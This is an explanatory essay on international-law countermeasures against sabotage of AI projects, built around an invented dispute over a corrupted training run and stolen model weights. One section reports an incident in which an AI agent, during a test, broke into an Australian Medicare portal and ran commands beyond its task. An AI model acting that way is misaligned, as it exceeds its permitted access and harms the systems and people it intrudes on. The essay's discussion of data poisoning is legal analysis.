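# Countermeasures in international law and the sabotage of private AI firms

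## Countermeasures, the sources of the rules, and a test case

In international law, a countermeasure is a breach of a duty owed to another state that the law excuses because it responds to that state's own breach and aims to make that state comply. Suppose a government seizes a neighbour's merchant ships and refuses to return them, and the neighbour then freezes that government's bank deposits, which a treaty between the two protects. The freeze would normally break the treaty, but it may be lawful as a way of getting the ships back.

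States resort to this kind of self-help because there is no international police force, and often no court whose judgment the other state has to accept. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body of jurists that drafted the modern rules, wrote in its commentary that countermeasures belong to a "decentralised system" in which injured states vindicate their own rights. The Commission also thought countermeasures were open to abuse, especially because states are so unequal in power. Many of the conditions on their use exist to limit that abuse.

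The disputes that shaped the law of countermeasures concerned matters such as air routes and a dam project on the Danube. AI raises a different question: if one state's agents attack another state's AI programme, may the victim sabotage the attacker's private AI firms in return? Breaking into a foreign company's computers and wrecking its work would very likely breach a duty to the company's home state. The victim would therefore need a legal excuse, and countermeasures are the obvious candidate.

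### The basic terms

Most lawyers start from the definitions in the Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, which the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces in full. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution means that the law treats a person's or group's conduct as the state's own. The official acts of state organs, such as a ministry or an army, are attributable to the state, while the acts of private people are attributable only in special circumstances. Domestic law does not change the result, so an operation abroad may be internationally wrongful even if the state's parliament authorised it.

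The state that commits the wrongful act is the responsible state. The injured state is the one whose right the act breached. Usually that is easy to see, because the responsible state owed the duty to that one state and no other. Where a state owes a duty to a whole group of states, or to all of them, Article 42 treats as injured a state that the breach specially affects. (It adds a rarer case, in which a breach radically changes the position of every other state to which the duty runs.)

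A state that commits a wrongful act must stop the act if it is still going on (cessation) and make good the injury it caused (reparation). A countermeasure is a way to pressure the state to meet these duties.

The injured state withholds performance of its obligation only "for the time being", in the words of Article 49. The obligation stays in force, so the state must perform it again once the excuse ends. The International Law Commission contrasted this with the right to suspend or terminate a treaty after the other party's material breach, under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Using that right changes the obligations themselves.

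A countermeasure also doesn't have to mirror the wrong it answers. The injured state may have no matching duty to suspend, and there are some wrongs that no state should copy. If the responsible state mistreats foreign prisoners, the injured state can't mistreat prisoners in return, but it might suspend an aviation agreement. Likewise, a state may respond to a cyber operation with a countermeasure that doesn't involve computers, or use a cyber operation to respond to a wrong that didn't involve them.

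### Other ways for a state to respond

The mildest response is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no international obligation. Expelling diplomats is the standard example. A state needs no legal justification for retorsion and doesn't have to prove that anyone wronged it first. Whether an act is retorsion depends on whether it breaches an obligation of the state, not on how harsh it is. The International Law Commission counted embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid among acts of retorsion. But if a trade treaty between two states forbids embargoes, an embargo between them is a breach, and the state that imposes it has to justify it as a countermeasure or in some other way. "Sanctions", the word most newspapers use, covers both retorsion and countermeasures, and the Commission avoided it as imprecise.

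Self-defence, under Article 51 of the UN Charter, is a response to an armed attack, a term most states reserve for the more serious uses of force. Its purpose is to repel the attack, as when a state shoots down bombers on their way to its cities. A state may use force in self-defence but not in taking countermeasures.

An armed reprisal also involves force, but it comes after the danger has passed. For example, troops from one country raid a border village and go home, and a month later the other country bombs their barracks as punishment. Older writers used "reprisals" for all otherwise unlawful self-help, armed or not. The word has since narrowed to measures that warring parties take against each other, and the Commission chose "countermeasures" for the rest. Outside a war, the Charter's ban on force prohibits bombing the barracks, and the Articles do not let a state avoid that ban by calling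 the bombing a countermeasure.

When a state prosecutes a foreign intelligence officer for computer crime in its own courts, it applies domestic law to an individual. Unless the officer has some immunity, the prosecution normally breaches no duty to the officer's government, so again it does not need to be justified as a countermeasure. Article 58 leaves individual responsibility outside the Articles. The state could prosecute the officer and also take countermeasures against the officer's government over the same break-in.

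There is also necessity, a separate excuse that doesn't depend on an earlier wrong by anyone.

### The 2001 Articles

No general treaty on countermeasures exists. The International Law Commission adopted its Articles in August 2001, but states have never turned them into a convention. Courts and governments widely treat the Articles as largely reflecting customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The Commission itself called the text a work of "codification and progressive development", so it was partly recording existing rules and partly proposing new ones. A government that dislikes one of the conditions on countermeasures can therefore always argue that it was a proposal.

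The provisions on countermeasures are short:

- **Article 22:** an act that breaches a duty to another state is not wrongful towards that state if, and as far as, it is a countermeasure that complies with the later chapter (Articles 49 to 54).
- **Article 49:** an injured state may take countermeasures only against the responsible state, only to induce it to meet its duties of cessation and reparation, and as far as possible in a way that lets normal performance resume.
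- **Article 50:** countermeasures may not touch certain duties, including the ban on force, the protection of fundamental human rights and the inviolability of diplomats.
- **Article 51:** countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question.
- **Article 52:** the injured state must first call on the other to comply, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate, with an exception to the last two steps for urgent measures, and it must hold back if the wrong has ceased and a court with binding powers has the dispute before it.
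- **Article 53:** the injured state must end its countermeasures as soon as the responsible state has complied.
- **Article 54:** the chapter leaves open what "lawful measures" other states, which are not themselves injured, may take.

These are default rules, and under Article 55 they do not apply where states have agreed on more specific ones. The Commission's example is the World Trade Organization, whose members must get authorisation through its dispute system before they retaliate over a proven breach.

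### Courts, the Tallinn Manual and national positions

The Commission built the Articles partly on decided cases. Arbitrators dealt with reprisals in the *Naulilaa* case of 1928, which concerned German action in Portugal's African colonies. A later tribunal upheld American countermeasures against France in a dispute over an air services agreement. Lawyers most often cite *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), in which the International Court of Justice ruled on a failed Hungarian and Slovak project to dam the Danube. The Court held that a countermeasure must respond to another state's earlier wrongful act and be directed against that state. The Court's judgments formally bind only the parties, but other courts follow its reasoning, and there are few other rulings on countermeasures. None of these disputes involved a cyber operation or an AI company, so applying them to sabotaged training runs means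 arguing by analogy.

The best-known attempt to make that analogy systematically is Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations. Nineteen experts wrote it under the direction of Michael Schmitt of the United States Naval War College. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn organised the work, but says the manual represents only the experts' views, not those of NATO or any state. The manual is not binding, but legal advisers use it because it is the most complete treatment available. Rule 20 sets out the general right to take countermeasures, and Rules 21 to 25 cover their purpose, limits, proportionality, which states may take them, and their effect on third parties. Rule 26 covers necessity.

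The CCDCOE began revising the manual in 2021 as the Tallinn Manual 3.0 project, and invited experts to suggest changes in light of newer state practice. *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025), an announcement by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, reports that the two lawyers contributed material on settling cyber disputes peacefully, so work was apparently still going on in mid-2025. As of December 2026 there is no sign of a published third edition, so the 2017 text is still the one to use.

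Experts can only say what they think international law is, but states make it, which is why national positions matter. A national position is a government's published statement of how it thinks international law applies to cyber operations. The practice of publishing them grew out of talks at the United Nations, which Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, trace from the late 1990s to 2025. In 2013 a group of government experts agreed that international law, including the law of state responsibility, applies to what states do with computers. A later group broke up in 2017 without consensus, partly over how the law applies, and in 2021 two UN processes encouraged states to share their national views voluntarily. Governments still disagree. Some think the existing law is sufficient and want to work out how it applies, while others, including Russia and Iran, want a new treaty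 to fill what they regard as gaps.

In the latest count, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, put the number of states with published positions at 37 in October 2026, fewer than one in five UN members. Latvia's cabinet approved a position on 1 December, which would presumably make 38 (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Cabinet of Ministers approves Latvia’s position*, 2026). The number is much higher if it includes states covered by the joint statements of the African Union and the European Union. Agnes Kasper, who heads the CCDCOE's law branch, told a Council of Europe committee in September 2025 that more than 100 countries had expressed a view individually or in common.

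The individual positions, which tend to be more detailed, come disproportionately from NATO members. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a paper in which Kasper and Karine Veersalu counted 17 NATO members with positions of their own in early 2026, and ten more that had spoken only through the EU. They also warned that a position's silence on an issue does not mean agreement. So a claim that "states accept" some rule about cyber countermeasures may rest on the positions of a couple of dozen governments, many of them NATO allies.

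The legal weight of these documents is disputed. Kasper told the Council of Europe committee that nearly all the officials and experts her project consulted gave them some weight. Many thought that a precisely worded statement could help interpret a treaty, or could serve as *opinio juris*, the evidence that a state regards a rule as legally binding. Customary law also requires state practice, and the experts disagreed about whether the documents count as that too. If they do, a government could supply both elements just by publishing a paper. Very few thought a position binds the government that issues it. National positions seem to be good evidence of what particular governments believe, and weaker evidence of what the law requires of everyone else.

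### The test case

The following dispute is invented, as are the three states and the company in it.

State A funds a large AI project. State B's intelligence service breaks into the project's computers and corrupts a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. State A loses 30 days of work and $120 million of computing. The service also copies the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

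Firm F is State B's leading AI company. It is privately owned, and some of its shareholders come from State A and a third country, State C. Firm F took no part in the break-in. It trains its models partly in data centres in State C.

State A wants to respond, and its officials have four proposals in front of them:

1. Interrupt Firm F's training for ten days.
2. Secretly corrupt the data on which Firm F trains its models.
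3. Delete Firm F's model weights, together with the backups.
4. Physically damage Firm F's data centre.

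## The first condition: a breach of international law by the other state

To justify countermeasures, State A has to show that the attack was attributable to State B and broke a duty State B owed to it. A loss alone is not enough, because governments can lawfully harm each other in many ways. For instance, one may outbid a rival for computer chips or offer the rival's best engineers double their salaries. If State A responded to that sort of harm by breaking a treaty, only State A would have violated international law.

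No general treaty deals with attacks on AI projects, so the duty has to come from rules that are mostly much older than computers. The main candidates are sovereignty, non-intervention and due diligence. (The ban on force is another, but corrupted data on undamaged machines probably doesn't reach it.)

### Sovereignty

A state has exclusive authority over its own territory. If police officers from State B arrest someone on a street in State A without permission, they violate State A's sovereignty, even if nobody gets hurt and the suspect is guilty. Lawyers agree on this, but they disagree about whether a hacker who breaks into State A's computers from State B also violates its sovereignty.

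Rule 4 of Tallinn Manual 2.0 forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The manual gives two tests for a violation. The first is the operation's effect on the state's territory. Physical damage is enough, and so is a loss of function that forces the victim to repair or replace hardware. The manual records no agreement on milder effects, though some of its experts wanted to include operations that only alter or delete data. The second test, which requires no damage, is whether the operation interferes with an inherently governmental function, such as collecting taxes, running elections or defending the country.

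Britain denies that there is such a rule. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said in 2018 that he couldn't derive a specific ban on cyber activity, beyond the ban on intervention, from the general principle of sovereignty. On this view sovereignty underlies other rules, much as respect for property underlies the offences of theft and burglary without being an offence itself.

The American position is close to this but less definite. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, told a military legal conference in March 2020 that there was too little state practice to show that customary law generally bans cyber operations in another state's territory when they amount to neither force nor intervention. The speech became an essay, *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of US Military Cyber Operations*. But a year later, the United States told a UN group of experts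 that such operations could break international law "in certain circumstances".

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada all treat sovereignty as a binding rule, but they differ on which cyber operations violate it. Germany excludes operations with negligible effects, and Canada looks for significant harmful effects. The French armed forces ministry took a stricter view in 2019, writing that even unauthorised penetration of French systems may violate sovereignty. The African Union went furthest in its 2024 common position, under which a state that enters computers on another state's territory without authority acts unlawfully, however little harm it does.

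Much of this disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Britain in effect asks for evidence that states accept a specific rule for computers, and there isn't much. Governments break into each other's networks all the time, and the victims seldom claim that the intruder violated their sovereignty. The other side starts from the old rule about territory, which already covers foreign police, soldiers and aircraft, and asks why computers should be an exception. The second approach seems to have better support, because states have agreed that existing international law applies to what they do with computers, and few governments have followed Britain. But this approach only gives State A a rule to invoke, and doesn't establish how much harm is enough to break it.

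In the test case, State B's service left the machines in working order, so someone who requires damaged hardware would find no violation. Under the German or Canadian approach, the loss of a month and $120 million is hard to call negligible. State A's argument would be stronger if the project serves its armed forces, because national defence is an inherently governmental function, whereas a subsidised project to build office software is not. State A therefore has a good argument that the corruption of the training run violated its sovereignty, but a government that shares Britain's view would reject it.

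### Non-intervention

The rule against intervention is well established. The International Court of Justice set out the two elements of a prohibited intervention in *Nicaragua* (1986), a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The interference must be coercive, and it must concern a matter that the target state is free to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Lawyers call these matters the state's *domaine réservé*, or reserved domain.

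Whether to build advanced AI, and for what purpose, is surely a matter for State A to decide. Coercion is harder to establish. On the narrow understanding, one state coerces another when it pressures the other into a choice, as State B would if it ruined one training run after another until State A agreed to sign a treaty. Here, State B only made the project slower and more expensive, without demanding anything.

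Several governments have a wider understanding, under which depriving the victim of control over the matter is enough. Australia refers to depriving a state of the ability to control or govern matters that are inherently its own. *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry, gives an example that fits this reading. One state's defence department disables the computers of another's tax office and corporate regulator to block a tax reform. The victim can't enforce its new laws, has to postpone the reform indefinitely and loses significant revenue.

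State A's position is weaker than that. It lost a month and could then restart the run, and nobody stopped it from pursuing its AI policy. If State B had kept the project from finishing any model for two years, the comparison with the tax office would be much closer. There is also some doubt whether a secret operation can coerce a state that hasn't noticed it. If State A's engineers had blamed the failed run on a bug, it would be strange to say that State B had forced State A to do anything, though State B might still have taken away State A's control. On these facts, intervention looks like a poor basis for countermeasures.

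### Due diligence

Sometimes the victim knows where an attack came from but can't prove who ordered it. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain never proved that Albania had laid the mines, but in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court described a general duty of states "not to allow knowingly" the use of their territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

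Rules 6 and 7 of the Tallinn Manual apply this duty to cyber operations. A state that knows of a cyber operation from its territory with serious adverse consequences for another state must take feasible measures to stop it. The measures don't have to succeed, and most of the manual's experts didn't think the state had to monitor its networks to detect such operations.

Governments are split over this as well. France, Germany and Japan accept a legal duty. Britain and Israel do not think customary law imposes one yet, and point out that a UN expert group included the same idea in a list of voluntary norms in 2015. Australia words its position cautiously. It says that a state with rights over activities on its territory also has responsibilities for them, and that a state that knows of a wrongful operation should take reasonable steps to end it, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN database.

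In the test case State B's own service carried out the break-in, so due diligence adds little. It would matter if State A could prove only that the attack came from a server in State B. State A could then send the server's address to State B's government, which could no longer claim ignorance. If State B did nothing, State A wouldn't have to show any link between the government and the hackers, because the conduct in question would be the state's own failure to act. Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, compared national positions on this point and argued that attribution is far more straightforward in such cases than governments seem to realise. However, the failure to act is a lesser wrong than the sabotage, so it justifies a smaller response.

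### When the victim is a private laboratory

State A pays for the project in the test case, but private companies do most of the world's advanced AI work. If State B had attacked a private laboratory in State A instead, State A could still be the injured state, because State B owes State A a duty to respect its territory regardless of who owns the computers there.

In July 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship belonging to the environmental group Greenpeace, in Auckland harbour, and killed a photographer on board. New Zealand complained that France had violated its sovereignty. At both governments' request, the UN Secretary-General settled the dispute, ruling that France should apologise for an attack "contrary to international law" and pay New Zealand $7 million. New Zealand had a claim of its own even though the ship was privately owned. The case is weaker evidence about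 someone who corrupts data from abroad, because the French agents were in New Zealand and used explosives.

Private ownership weakens State A's other arguments. A company that trains a model for sale isn't performing an inherently governmental function, although one that does so under a defence contract might be. The rule against intervention is also harder to invoke, because the company's research plan is not a decision of the state. State A would have to argue that the attack targeted the laboratory in order to defeat State A's national AI policy.

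The location of the computers matters more than the company's nationality. If a company from State A trains its models in State C, an attack on those machines affects State C's territory, and State C rather than State A may be the injured state. The company itself may not take countermeasures, which Rule 24 of the Tallinn Manual reserves for states. A company that breaks into its attacker's network on its own initiative is probably committing a crime.

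### Copying the weights

After breaking in, State B's service corrupted the training run, which did damage, and copied the weights, which was espionage. The law treats these acts differently. Under Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual, peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method a state uses might.

The usual explanation is that nearly all states spy, and no treaty forbids it in general. Ney gave both reasons in his speech, and thought there was no ban even on spying that involves some physical or virtual intrusion. States can dislike being spied on without thinking that international law forbids it. This answers the objection that governments wouldn't hide their spying, or prosecute the foreign spies they catch, if spying were a right.

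A theft is unlawful if the method used breaks some other rule. If an agent of State B walks into the data centre with a memory stick, most of the Tallinn experts would find a violation of sovereignty, because the agent is physically in State A without its consent. If the program that copies the weights also wrecks the storage system, the damage counts just as it would in an act of sabotage. If State B takes the weights from the computers of State A's embassy, it breaches the rule that diplomatic archives are inviolable. The experts did not agree about a hidden back door that only lets the spies return.

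The experts disagreed about whether the value of what is stolen matters. A few thought that remote theft could be serious enough to become unlawful, as when the thieves take nuclear launch codes. The majority looked only at the method. This disagreement is important for AI because a set of weights might embody billions of dollars of research, and the model might be dangerous in the wrong hands. On the majority's approach, copying the weights remotely breaks no rule, and State A still has its own copy.

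In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies, and the G20 made a similar commitment later that year. These are political promises rather than treaties, so if a state broke one, other states could respond with protest and retorsion but not countermeasures. The promises also cover only theft for commercial advantage. State B would break such a promise if its service gave the stolen weights to Firm F to sell, but probably not if the service studied them in a military laboratory.

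So State A can add the theft to its list of wrongs if it accepts the African Union's view that unauthorised entry is itself a violation. Otherwise it probably has no right to take countermeasures over the weights, even though it may regard losing its lead to State B as much worse than losing a month.

### Corn and Jensen on sabotaging a rival's AI

Some lawyers would go further and say that even the corrupted training run need not have broken any rule. The American law professors Corn and Jensen (2023) asked in *“Attacking” Big Data* whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development, for example by poisoning the data on which Chinese systems train. They summarised their chapter in a post on the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They stressed that they weren't recommending the idea. They considered sabotage of a rival that has not attacked anyone,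 but their argument would apply just as well to State B's operation.

They begin with the long history of states sabotaging each other in peacetime, including the rigged software that the United States supplied to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. They argue that data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force. When they wrote, no state had claimed that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, was one. On intervention, they argue that corrupting data is not coercive in itself and that what matters is the outcome the attacker intends. The operation might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of some protected prerogative. Whether it is coercive could also depend on where the data came from and how valuable it was to the AI project.

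Corn and Jensen conclude that cyber sabotage, like espionage, is not wrongful in itself under any identifiable rule. They think a carefully designed operation could impede China's AI without crossing any legal threshold.

The first half of that conclusion is right, but if State B's operation violated State A's sovereignty, it makes no difference that there is no separate rule about sabotage. Corn and Jensen never discuss sovereignty in the post. They call non-intervention the primary restraint below the level of force, and say that an operation that involves neither force nor prohibited intervention would not "otherwise be barred by international law". That follows only if Britain is right about sovereignty. Their view also isn't independent support for the American position, because Ney's essay thanks Corn for his help.

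Their history is also weaker evidence than it looks, because states usually keep sabotage secret and deny it afterwards, so it is little evidence of what they believe the law allows. Another of their examples is the German sabotage of Black Tom, a munitions depot in New York harbour, in 1916, when Germany and the United States were still at peace. In 1939 a German-American claims commission held Germany responsible for the explosion. The commission's powers came from a post-war treaty, so its decision doesn't establish a customary rule, but it is hardly evidence that states regard sabotage as lawful.

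Still, suppose Corn and Jensen are right about what State B did. State A then has no right to take countermeasures, because State B committed no breach. But State A doesn't need that right to respond in kind. If corrupting a rival's training run breaks no rule, State A may corrupt one of State B's as an act of retorsion, which doesn't have to meet any of the conditions on countermeasures.

The reverse also holds. If State B's operation was a breach, a matching operation by State A would be a breach too, unless State A can excuse it. State A can't say that entering its own computers was unlawful and that entering State B's is not. The result depends on the view of sovereignty that one takes:

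| View of sovereignty | Corrupting the training run | Copying the weights remotely | If State A does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised entry violates it (African Union) | Breach | Breach | Either act needs an excuse |
| Only effects above some threshold violate it (Germany, Canada) | Probably a breach | Probably no breach | The corruption needs an excuse, the copying probably doesn't |
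| It is not a separate rule (Britain) | Breach only if the act is coercive or amounts to force | Probably no breach | An excuse is needed only if the act is coercive or amounts to force |

The British view gives a government more freedom to attack and less protection when someone attacks it. State A may want to consider that before choosing a legal argument, since the choice will also affect it in later disputes.

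State A should also be careful about what counts as doing the same as State B. Interrupting Firm F's training for ten days is milder than what State B did. Deleting all of Firm F's weights and backups, or damaging its data centre, goes much further and could break rules that State B's operation did not. Even if State B acted lawfully, State A would need a separate justification for these more severe acts.

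### Attribution

State B's intelligence service is an organ of the state, so under Article 4 its acts are State B's acts. Under Article 7, this is true even if the officers exceeded their orders. The test for attribution is stricter when a government works through people who are not part of a state organ.

Article 5 covers bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private company that runs prisons. Under Article 8, a state is responsible for the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Australia's position, in the Cyber Policy Portal, lists the same main grounds for attributing cyber operations to a state.

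The leading test of control comes from *Nicaragua*. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but the International Court of Justice refused to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. In 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court considered the looser test but kept effective control for questions of state responsibility.

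The Court's test is hard to meet for cyber operations. Suppose a ministry in State B pays a group of hackers, gives them tools and suggests that AI companies abroad would make good targets. If the hackers choose State A's project and run the break-in themselves, their acts are probably not attributable to State B. They would be attributable if the ministry told the hackers to corrupt that project's training run.

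Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. Militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and Iran's leaders then approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. The Court held in 1980 that this had made the occupation an act of the state. Praise alone is not enough, so State B would not become responsible merely because its president congratulated the hackers on television.

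### An AI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

An intrusion in June 2026 shows how an AI company can harm a foreign state without, as far as anyone knows, instructions from any government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. In an internal test, OpenAI had assigned an agent, an AI system that takes actions on its own, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then tried a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

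There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything.

Australian ministers described the intrusion in terms of domestic law. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the entry "unauthorised". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes him as saying that the incident raised questions about whether the law had been broken, which a taskforce would examine. Australia's cybercrime law prohibits computer intrusions, but an offence might be hard to prove.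 In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company behind the agent had them.

The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one was to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that took no reasonable steps to prevent harm their models caused.

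Australia would have to connect the intrusion to the United States before it could take countermeasures. OpenAI is not an American state organ, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the American government instructed or controlled the test. A claim based on due diligence would also be weak, because the United States would have to have known about the intrusion while it could still do something, and OpenAI itself noticed only about two months later. On some views of sovereignty, the intrusion would be a breach if a state had carried it out, but on the known facts Australia has no wrongful act by a state to respond to.

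Things would be different if a government agency had been running the agent. The agency couldn't escape responsibility just by saying that the software had misbehaved, because the Articles contain no general requirement that a state intend its breach. Some rules do depend on intent, though, and an accident would probably not count as coercion. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, similarly concludes that the core legal issues are not new, but that an AI system's unpredictable behaviour makes the state using it more likely to break the law.

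This gives governments an obvious excuse. State B could claim that a commercial AI agent carried out the break-in after straying from its task during a test. State A would then need evidence that State B's service was behind it.

### Proof and mistakes

In factual attribution, investigators may find that the intruders used certain servers or reused code from an earlier operation. Legal attribution is the further step of connecting the people responsible to a state under the Articles. Australia distinguishes between the two and says that states may attribute operations on their own judgement but should act reasonably on the facts before them.

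No treaty or judgment fixes how certain an injured state must be before it takes countermeasures. The usual answer is that its conclusion must be reasonable, and many lawyers would expect stronger evidence for a more drastic response. Britain and several other governments say that a state has no legal duty to publish its evidence, which might expose its spies or methods. A UN expert group said in 2015 that states should substantiate their accusations, but it did not call this a legal duty.

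A court may require more evidence than the government had when it acted. In the 1980s the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms and claimed self-defence, partly because a mine had damaged one of its warships. When the International Court of Justice decided the case in 2003, it found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and it rejected the American justification. The case concerned force, so the Court might accept weaker evidence for a milder measure.

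According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and may be responsible for a wrongful act if the assessment is wrong. The United States has accepted this. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a state could be responsible if it identified the wrong attacker, or if the act it was responding to turned out not to be wrongful.

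The Articles contain no exception for a reasonable mistake. Some lawyers think there should be one, because cyber operations are hard to trace and a victim may have to respond quickly. The lack of an exception makes some sense, though, because a reasonable mistake would harm State B and its companies as much as a careless one.

State A could go wrong in either of the ways Egan described. It might have identified the right attacker and still lose if a court agreed with Britain about sovereignty and found no coercion. Or another country's service might have routed the attack through State B's computers and left traces that pointed to State B. In that case, if State A had breached a duty to State B by interrupting Firm F's training, State A would be the responsible state. It would have to end the breach and make good the injury, and State B could take countermeasures of its own.

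## The permitted purpose: cessation and reparation, not punishment

Even if a court would agree with State A that State B corrupted the training run and broke international law by doing so, Article 49(1) lets State A take countermeasures only to induce State B to meet the duties that follow from the breach. Those duties are chiefly to stop the wrongful act and make good the injury. Rule 21 of the Tallinn Manual sets the same limit for cyber operations.

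One test of a proposed measure is what State B could do now to end it. In the earlier example, the government can return the seized ships and get its bank deposits back. If its neighbour would keep the deposits frozen anyway, the freeze is a punishment.

Older reprisals were often punitive. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, notes suggestions that countermeasures also have a punitive purpose, but finds general agreement today that they don't. A Chinese team and a European team wrote *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024) together. Both agreed that the purpose of countermeasures is compliance, not punishment, although the Chinese team wasn't sure that states may yet take them in cyberspace at all. Canada's national position, which the CCDCOE reproduces, expressly rules out retaliation.

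One reason for the rule is that State A is judging its own case. The Articles let it decide, at its own risk, that State B owes it something. Letting it decide what punishment State B deserves would go much further, since states are legal equals and none has authority to sentence another. The rule also preserves State B's incentive to comply, because a state that will suffer either way has little reason to do so. The arbitrators in the air services dispute wrote that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

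Tribunals don't have to accept a government's account of its purpose. Mexico once taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which hurt American corn syrup producers. It defended the tax as a countermeasure against American breaches of the North American trade agreement. In *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007) the arbitrators rejected that defence because they found Mexico had wanted to protect its sugar industry, not to make the United States comply.

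State A could face the same problem, because its own AI programme competes with Firm F and benefits from Firm F's setbacks. If the minutes of the meeting show that officials chose Firm F because it was about to overtake that programme, a tribunal might well treat the operation as industrial policy.

Reparation makes up the victim's loss, and delaying Firm F would not do that. Those officials might reply that State B's attack put State A 30 days behind, so a 30-day delay for Firm F would restore the previous balance. But the delay would give State A back none of its computing or its engineers' time. It would impose a second loss on the other side, and State B would still owe the $120 million.

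### Deterrence

Officials who know they may not take revenge will probably say they want to restore deterrence, arguing that State B attacked because it expected no consequences and will attack again unless it faces some.

Michael Schmitt, who later directed the work on Tallinn Manual 2.0, argued in *“Below the Threshold” Cyber Operations* (2014) that countermeasures react to a past wrong and that a state may not use them for deterrence. He also thought a measure that would only worsen the dispute was mere retaliation, though he admitted that states sometimes retaliate in practice.

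Countermeasures are hard to separate entirely from deterrence, because they work by imposing consequences for a breach, and other governments will notice those consequences. The Articles don't prohibit State A from welcoming that effect. Suppose State A freezes State B's assets until State B pays for the lost computing, and State A's prime minister tells parliament that this will teach others a lesson. The speech is unwise, but the freeze is tied to a lawful demand and will end when State B meets it. If State A instead destroys a month of Firm F's work and demands nothing, the sabotage isn't a countermeasure, even if it prevents the next attack.

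The law takes some account of future attacks. In Schmitt's example, a state has suffered a series of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer system with traffic until it stops responding. If the state can reasonably conclude that more are coming, it may take countermeasures to make the attacker end the series. Dias similarly thinks that closely connected operations may form a single continuing breach, depending on whether the same state carries them out and how closely they are linked in time and cause. State B's attack was a single break-in, so State A would need evidence that it belonged to a campaign, not just a general belief that State B is hostile.

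State A might also demand "appropriate assurances and guarantees of non-repetition", which Article 30 requires a responsible state to offer if the circumstances call for them. For instance, State B could promise in writing to leave AI projects alone, or it could withdraw the orders under which its service acted.

Lawyers have questioned whether a state may take countermeasures to get a promise that the breach won't be repeated. The text of Article 49 suggests that it may, because it refers to all the responsible state's duties under Part Two of the Articles, which includes Article 30. But the International Law Commission's commentary describes those duties as stopping the breach and making reparation, and does not mention assurances. Dias says the Commission's answer depends on whether the measure is proportionate to the injury. On that approach, State A could reasonably ask for an assurance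 along with its money. If State B had already paid in full, sabotaging a company just to obtain a written promise would be very difficult to defend.

An assurance is also a poor substitute for deterrence. Once State B gives an adequate assurance, State A has to accept it and stop its countermeasures, but the officials who want deterrence usually don't believe State B's promises.

Governments can still pursue deterrence through acts that are lawful in themselves. The 2018 US cyber strategy promised to impose consequences on hostile states to deter them. If those consequences are retorsion or criminal charges, Article 49 normally does not apply.

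### An attack that is already over

Cessation makes sense only while the breach continues. Article 14 distinguishes a continuing breach from a completed one whose effects last. A state that occupies a foreign embassy commits a continuing breach until it leaves, whereas a state that shoots down a foreign airliner completes its breach at once, even though the deaths are permanent.

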